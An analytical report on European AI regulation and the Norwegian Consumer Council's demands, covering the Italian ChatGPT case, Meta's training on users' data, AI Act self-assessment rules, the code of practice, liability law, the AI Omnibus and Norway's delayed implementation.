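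A companion answer from the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs addressed a letter from the Danish consumer council. In it, Bjerre wrote that the government fully intended to use existing EU law and was coordinating enforcement across ministries. She also mentioned 100 million kroner for AI research and development.

Myrstad could be pleased with the principle, but a consumer council that asks for enforcement needs at least one of three things Bjerre did not offer: an explanation of which law covered which recommendation, the announcement of an investigation, or a promise of money for the enforcement agencies.

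### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access there. ChatGPT returned on 28 April with a new privacy notice, age requirements, and ways to request erasure and opt out of training.

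The Consumer Council called these changes "quick fixes". OpenAI admitted that it might be unable to correct false statements about people. The more serious question was whether it had any legal basis for training on their data. The GDPR is the same throughout the EU, so if OpenAI had no legal basis in Italy, it had none in any other member state.

In November 2024 the Garante decided that OpenAI had begun training without identifying a legal basis, and had failed to report the breach, inform people properly or check users' ages. It fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

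On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome (2026) annulled the whole decision without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company established in the EU answers mainly to the authority in the country of its main or only establishment. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's subsidiary in Ireland on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its sanctions procedure. The Garante had referred the breaches it considered ongoing to Ireland and kept those it considered finished. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction, so the Garante should have referred them all.

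Lawyers disagree about what happens next. ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. For example, OpenAI's 72-hour deadline for reporting the leak passed the day before the company incorporated its Irish subsidiary. If Christakis and Monga are right, there may be no authority that can act on the leak. In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court.

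The ruling does not contradict Myrstad's claim that existing law reaches generative AI. It exposes a problem about which country's authority may apply that law, and stronger duties in the AI Act would not have solved it. The joint investigations that the Consumer Council wanted would not have solved it either, since they concern cooperation between different kinds of agency. (The Council did note that the GDPR was slow and complicated to enforce across borders.)

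The temporary ban achieved more than the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, so annulling the fine left none in force. The ban had led OpenAI to change the product within weeks, at least in ways that were easy for the company.

### Meta's training data

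The Consumer Council tried the same approach. In June 2024 Meta told Facebook and Instagram users that it would train AI on their posts and pictures unless they opted out. It claimed a "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that allows companies to use personal data without consent unless people's rights outweigh that interest. On 6 June the Consumer Council and noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority, Datatilsynet, and noyb filed similar complaints in other countries. Blyverket, who spoke for the Consumer Council that day, said the matter was urgent because nobody could remove personal data from a model once training had begun.

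Later that month the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the pause lasted nearly a year, and Meta resumed with clearer notices, better ways to object, and technical measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's output. The complaints added to the pressure, but the Irish authority had also been in intensive talks with Meta, so it is hard to say how much credit the Consumer Council deserves.

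The Norwegian Consumer Council did not think Meta's new terms were good enough. On 22 May 2025, five days before training was due to start, Myrstad and Blyverket signed a letter to Meta on the Council's behalf (Norwegian Consumer Council, 2025). They argued that Meta had not shown why its interest outweighed its users' rights, and that it could not set a deadline for objections when the GDPR lets people object at any time. The opt-out did not help people without accounts, or children in photos that others had posted. Digi.no's *Datatilsynet bekymret over Meta-trening av KI-modeller i Europa* reported that Datatilsynet had raised the same concern about other people's photos. The letter also objected under consumer law that Meta called its WhatsApp chatbot "optional" but made it very difficult to remove.

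A German consumer organisation had already asked a court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May, accepting in summary proceedings that Meta could rely on a legitimate interest. Meta then went ahead. The Norwegian complaint had gone to Ireland in September 2024. noyb's *C081-01 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* records a preliminary draft decision in May 2025 and lists the case as pending.

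The Irish authority got a firmer result against X under the same law. In August 2024 it went to the High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on EU users' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. The authority settled for better conditions from Meta. A Norwegian who missed the notices in May 2025 may therefore have years of public posts in Meta's models, and a final decision in the Consumer Council's favour would come after those posts had been used. Tobias Judin of Datatilsynet warned in Computer Weekly's *Norwegian data privacy experts sound alarm over generative AI* that an order to erase personal data may mean erasing the whole model.

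## The final Act measured against his demands

Myrstad does not appear to have published a verdict on the December 2023 deal or on the Act as adopted. The nearest substitute dates from autumn 2025, when he and Gunstein Instefjord, acting director of Forbrukerrådet (the Consumer Council), signed the council's response to the Norwegian government's draft law for bringing the Act into force in Norway. They welcomed the government's wish to move quickly. Their main worry was how much the Act leaves to the companies it regulates.

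### Companies that classify their own systems

Myrstad and Instefjord objected that the Act largely lets businesses judge their own compliance, without requiring an independent third party to check it. Their example was Article 6(3), which could apply, for instance, to a firm that sells software to recruiters.

Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the firm must presume its software is high-risk unless it concludes that the software poses no significant risk in practice. Article 6(3) gives four grounds for that conclusion: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already finished, detects departures from earlier human decisions without replacing them, or only prepares an assessment. If the firm thinks one of these applies, it writes down its reasons, enters the system in an EU register, and can then sell the software without meeting the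 other high-risk requirements. No outsider has to agree, but the firm must show its reasons to the supervisory authority on request.

The response leaves out an important limit on the exemption, which never applies to a system that profiles individuals, as the law firm BAHR's *The EU AI Act* points out. Software that ranks job applicants evaluates people from their personal data, so it stays high-risk even if its maker disagrees. Software that only converts CVs to a standard format can use the exemption, and few people would object. The difficult cases are in between, such as a tool that summarises applications. It may count as preparatory even if the recruiter reads only the summaries.

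Norway's equality and anti-discrimination ombud made the same criticism more sharply. Its *Høringssvar til KI-loven* (Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet, 2025) called Article 6(3) the Act's greatest weakness and recalled that earlier drafts had automatically treated every listed system as high-risk. *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act* (Meyer, 2023) reported that the technology industry association CCIA had welcomed the same change when negotiators reached their deal, but still found the duties too strict.

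Providers that accept the high-risk label do not usually need an outside assessment either. The ombud cited an example from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, of a system that detects skin cancer better in light-skinned patients than in dark-skinned ones. Its provider could define the purpose as detecting cancer in light skin, or declare a lower accuracy level for dark skin. The system would then perform as documented while giving some patients worse care. The example is awkward because other EU law often requires an outside assessment of medical software, but a provider of recruitment software could define its purpose or declare its accuracy in the same way.

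The ombud called this self-regulation, which is not quite right if the word means rules without penalties. An authority can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but how well that penalty works depends on the inspectors.

### The remedies he signed

Myrstad and Instefjord therefore asked for an authority with enough resources to find breaches. They wanted it to be fully independent, although the ministry had concluded that the Act did not require this. One reason was that foreign governments might otherwise see a decision against one of their companies as political, which is a real concern for a small country that supervises American firms. Myrstad and Instefjord also wanted the authority to be able to go to court when an appeals body overturns one of its decisions on a matter of principle.

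They asked the ministry to quickly name the bodies that protect fundamental rights under Article 77, which can demand documents and request tests of high-risk systems. Otherwise, inspectors from a product safety background might judge questions of privacy or discrimination without expert help. The ministry's provisional list included the data protection and consumer authorities but omitted the equality ombud. The ombud assumed this was an oversight.

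The second remedy was a national ban on remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, typically by their faces. The Act bans only live use by the police in public places, with exceptions. Article 5(5) lets countries adopt stricter rules, and Myrstad and Instefjord argued that these could cover shops and advertisers. The wording supports this reading, although it comes at the end of a paragraph about police use. They also cited the government's privacy commission, without mentioning that Myrstad had been a member. The ombud backed the proposed national ban because the technology makes more mistakes with minorities.

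Finally, they wanted common guidance for public bodies on generative AI. The government was pressing agencies to use AI but left them largely alone with the choice of tools. A single agency has little chance of finding out what data a supplier trained its model on, or of negotiating the terms. The response proposed that the state sign framework agreements and check suppliers' claims about safety and privacy centrally. (It also called AI the world's most energy-intensive technology as early as May 2023, which cannot be right when steelmaking uses far more.)

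In his 2025 slides *Strukturelle KI-utfordringer for offentlig sektor*, Myrstad drew on the experience of his employer, the Consumer Council. The Council had eight principles for using AI and a staged procedure for approving each new tool. He still concluded that many of the assessments were impossible to make responsibly, because central guidelines were missing and the companies disclosed too little. If an organisation that had written a report on generative AI could not vet the tools properly, a small municipality can hardly do better. The slides cite Tromsø, where the municipality used AI in planning a new school structure and several errors came to light.

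### Two earlier verdicts

On 15 May 2024, six days before the Act's final approval, Myrstad gave a talk on generative AI for the Norwegian Consumer Council. One slide listed what had to happen: enforcement of existing law, implementation of the AI Act and other new laws (including standards), political direction, and new regulatory measures. This suggests that he thought the Act was useful but insufficient, though the slide does not specify the new measures.

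BEUC gave a much clearer opinion, though it was not Myrstad's own. On 9 December 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called the deal "a historic moment" in the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, while BEUC called it "underwhelming". BEUC welcomed the ban on social scoring and the stricter rules for insurance. It objected that the models behind ChatGPT would face no independent audit and too little transparency, and Ursula Pachl criticised an "over-reliance on companies' goodwill to self-regulate". Like Myrstad, BEUC also wanted authorities to use product safety, data protection and consumer law as a safety net.

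Some of BEUC's criticisms were too broad. It complained that emotion recognition would remain legal, but the final Act bans it in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons. The Act puts other uses on the high-risk list, which was the minimum BEUC had asked for in October. BEUC also said that toys with AI would be "basically unregulated". A toy is high-risk if the AI is a safety component and toy law requires an outside assessment, but a talking doll with a chatbot inside may well fall outside that category. BEUC's complaint about virtual assistants was largely correct.

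### Demands and outcomes

The table compares the main demands of the Consumer Council and BEUC with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Demand | Outcome | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for all developers of general-purpose models | Partly met: documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content. Open models are mostly exempt from the first two | 53 |
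| Risk reduction for every such model, without a separate tier | Rejected: only models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations, need risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | 51, 55 |
| Disclosure of AI content | Largely met for chatbots, deepfakes and machine-readable marking, but with no specific duty to disclose commercial influence | 50 |
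| Explanation of significant decisions | Only for most of the listed high-risk uses | 86 |
| Right to complain | Met, but without a new right to sue an authority that does nothing | 85 |
| Collective redress | Met | 110 |
| Independent audit of models | Not required, although the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so | 92 |
| Prior approval of risky uses | Mostly rejected: providers usually assess themselves, except for some biometric systems and products that already need outside assessment | 43 |

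The consumer groups did better on procedure than on substance. A consumer organisation can now go to court on behalf of many people at once, but only over a breach, and the Act imposes few duties on an ordinary consumer chatbot. An app like Replika must tell users that it is an AI. The ban on manipulation applies only if the technique distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The Act does not include the restrictions on emojis and simulated emotion that the Consumer Council had suggested.

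The duty to inform companies that build on a model is a more solid gain. A firm that builds a shopping assistant on someone else's model can now demand information about that model's capabilities and limitations, though not access to the training data.

The final Act places lighter obligations on deployers than Parliament's text did. Only public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess the effect on fundamental rights. The Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet noted that this exempts most private employers, despite known cases of discrimination in recruitment. It also feared that the assessment would become a box-ticking exercise.

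### Is the code of practice self-regulation?

The Act describes the duties for general-purpose models only briefly and leaves the details to a code of practice. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began to apply. Independent experts had drafted it after consulting companies, governments, researchers and civil society. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the longer chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk.

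Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. Meta has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

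Myrstad's criticism of self-regulation does not apply here, because a public authority can penalise companies for breaking the underlying law. Nor does the Consumer Council's 2023 objection that a code would come before the law it was supposed to match. His criticism applies much more to the voluntary AI Pact for the transition period, which Wikborg Rein's *Update following the 9 December 2023 agreement on the AI Act* describes, since companies risked nothing by ignoring their pledges.

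The code still gives companies considerable freedom. Under the safety chapter, each developer sets the level of systemic risk it will accept and measures its model against that level. The chapter requires independent external evaluators in many cases, which goes beyond the Act and partly addresses BEUC's complaint about audits. But a developer can proceed without them if it has searched and found nobody qualified.

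### The accountant's claim today

In December 2023 the law firm Portolano Cavallo expected the AI Act and the two liability proposals to make it easier for claimants to obtain evidence and prove their case, and predicted more lawsuits. Only one of the liability proposals became law. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the other, the AI Liability Directive, because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

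The EU adopted the revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. It covers software, as the Commission had proposed, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the claimant has shown that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

These rules would help someone injured by a chatbot's dangerous advice, but they do little for the accountant whom a chatbot falsely calls a fraudster. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not lost clients or a damaged reputation on their own. Psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised, so sleeping badly is probably not enough. Even if she had a diagnosis, the company would argue that the false sentence is not a product but information, which the directive's preamble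 excludes from its scope.

She still depends on national defamation or negligence law to seek redress for her lost clients and damaged reputation, without the help the AI Liability Directive would have given her. Her best option under EU law may be the GDPR, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and provides compensation for non-material damage. She would have to show a breach and actual harm, but the company would then have to prove it was in no way responsible. This outcome is worse for her than the proposals the Consumer Council had criticised as too weak.

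### What the AI Omnibus changed

In a Bluesky post on 13 November 2025, Myrstad invited people to sign a letter asking the Norwegian government to defend digital rights against changes the Commission was planning. Forbrukerrådet's *Regjeringen må verne om grunnleggende digitale rettigheter* (2025), the open letter of 18 November, warned that the "simplification" would significantly weaken people's rights, including their protection against AI. A month later, BEUC's *Consumer views on Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025) made a similar complaint and reminded governments of the Commission's assurances that simplification would not lead to a wave of deregulation.

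The package's amendments to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to BAHR, the rules for listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The definition of a listed high-risk use did not change. The right to an explanation depends on the rules for listed uses, so probably no one will benefit from it before December 2027.

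BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) lists the other changes. The Omnibus moved AI in machinery out of the Act's stricter requirements and into sector rules that, in BEUC's view, do not address AI risks. It gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to label AI-generated content. From the same date, it banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, after users of xAI's Grok had produced thousands of sexualised pictures of women and children. The *Ghost in the machine* report had described this misuse of image generators three years earlier.

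The negotiators also kept the requirement that companies register systems they themselves have exempted under Article 6(3). The Commission had proposed dropping this requirement, which would have made such decisions almost invisible. BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) welcomed the decision to keep registration but regretted that companies would have to disclose less. BEUC also worried that the EU could later grant further exemptions through delegated acts, which the Commission adopts without a full legislative procedure.

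There was a reasonable case for some of this. In their announcement, the EU negotiators presented the delay as a way to avoid legal uncertainty while companies waited for standards and other support. Teige (2026) reports in *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* that the Norwegian ministry later gave a similar explanation, saying that common standards, guidance and national supervision were all taking longer than expected. The retail association EuroCommerce, quoted by EUbusiness, supported the deal on condition that it brought simpler and clearer rules.

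A company that must prove its recruitment tool is accurate enough needs to know how to measure accuracy, so late standards justify a delay. They don't justify collecting less information in the register or moving machinery out of the stricter rules. The delay also leaves an applicant whom a faulty system rejects in 2026 with only older laws to rely on.

The Consumer Council drew that conclusion in a joint letter to EU policymakers in February 2026. The Council and its co-signatories asked them to "double down on the enforcement of existing laws" and to close loopholes with a strong Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law against addictive design and other manipulation (Forbrukerrådet, 2026). But the Commission has proposed revising one of those existing laws to let companies rely on "legitimate interest" as the legal ground for training AI on personal data. Meta used this ground, and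 the Consumer Council disputed it. If the proposal becomes law, complaints like the one against Meta will be much harder to win.

### Norway's own law

In Norway the Act is still not in force. According to BAHR, the consultation on the draft law was dated 30 June 2025 and drew close to 150 responses. The government missed its target of late summer 2026 and now hopes to present a bill in spring 2027, though this depends on the EEA negotiations. When the transparency duties took effect in the EU in August, Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reported that Norway and the EEA were far behind. On 30 October the government opened another consultation, on the Omnibus changes.

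In the meantime, the Act still applies to Norwegian companies when the output of their systems is used in the EU. Norwegian consumers, however, have no national authority that can act on a complaint under it. The lag is less serious because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, so they would not apply yet anyway. For now, Norwegians lack the bans, the disclosure duties and the right to complain.

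The Consumer Council has turned to national law to secure the right to reach a human, one of its 2023 demands that the AI Act did not meet. Its director, Mette Fossum, rather than Myrstad, made the proposal in November 2026. According to Kaldestad, 57 per cent of the businesses in the Council's sample offered a customer service chatbot. Consumers spent an average of 4.6 hours on a complaint, and 22 per cent of those who met obstacles gave up. Fossum said that people have enough rights but find them too demanding to use.

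The figures do not show how much of this chatbots cause, since people also wait on the telephone and search for contact details. The proposal is still practicable. An EU directive on financial services sold at a distance already entitles customers to deal with a human when a company uses a chatbot before they sign a contract. Gudbrandsdal Energi, a Norwegian power company, introduced a chatbot early and then dropped it because staff often solved customers' problems faster.
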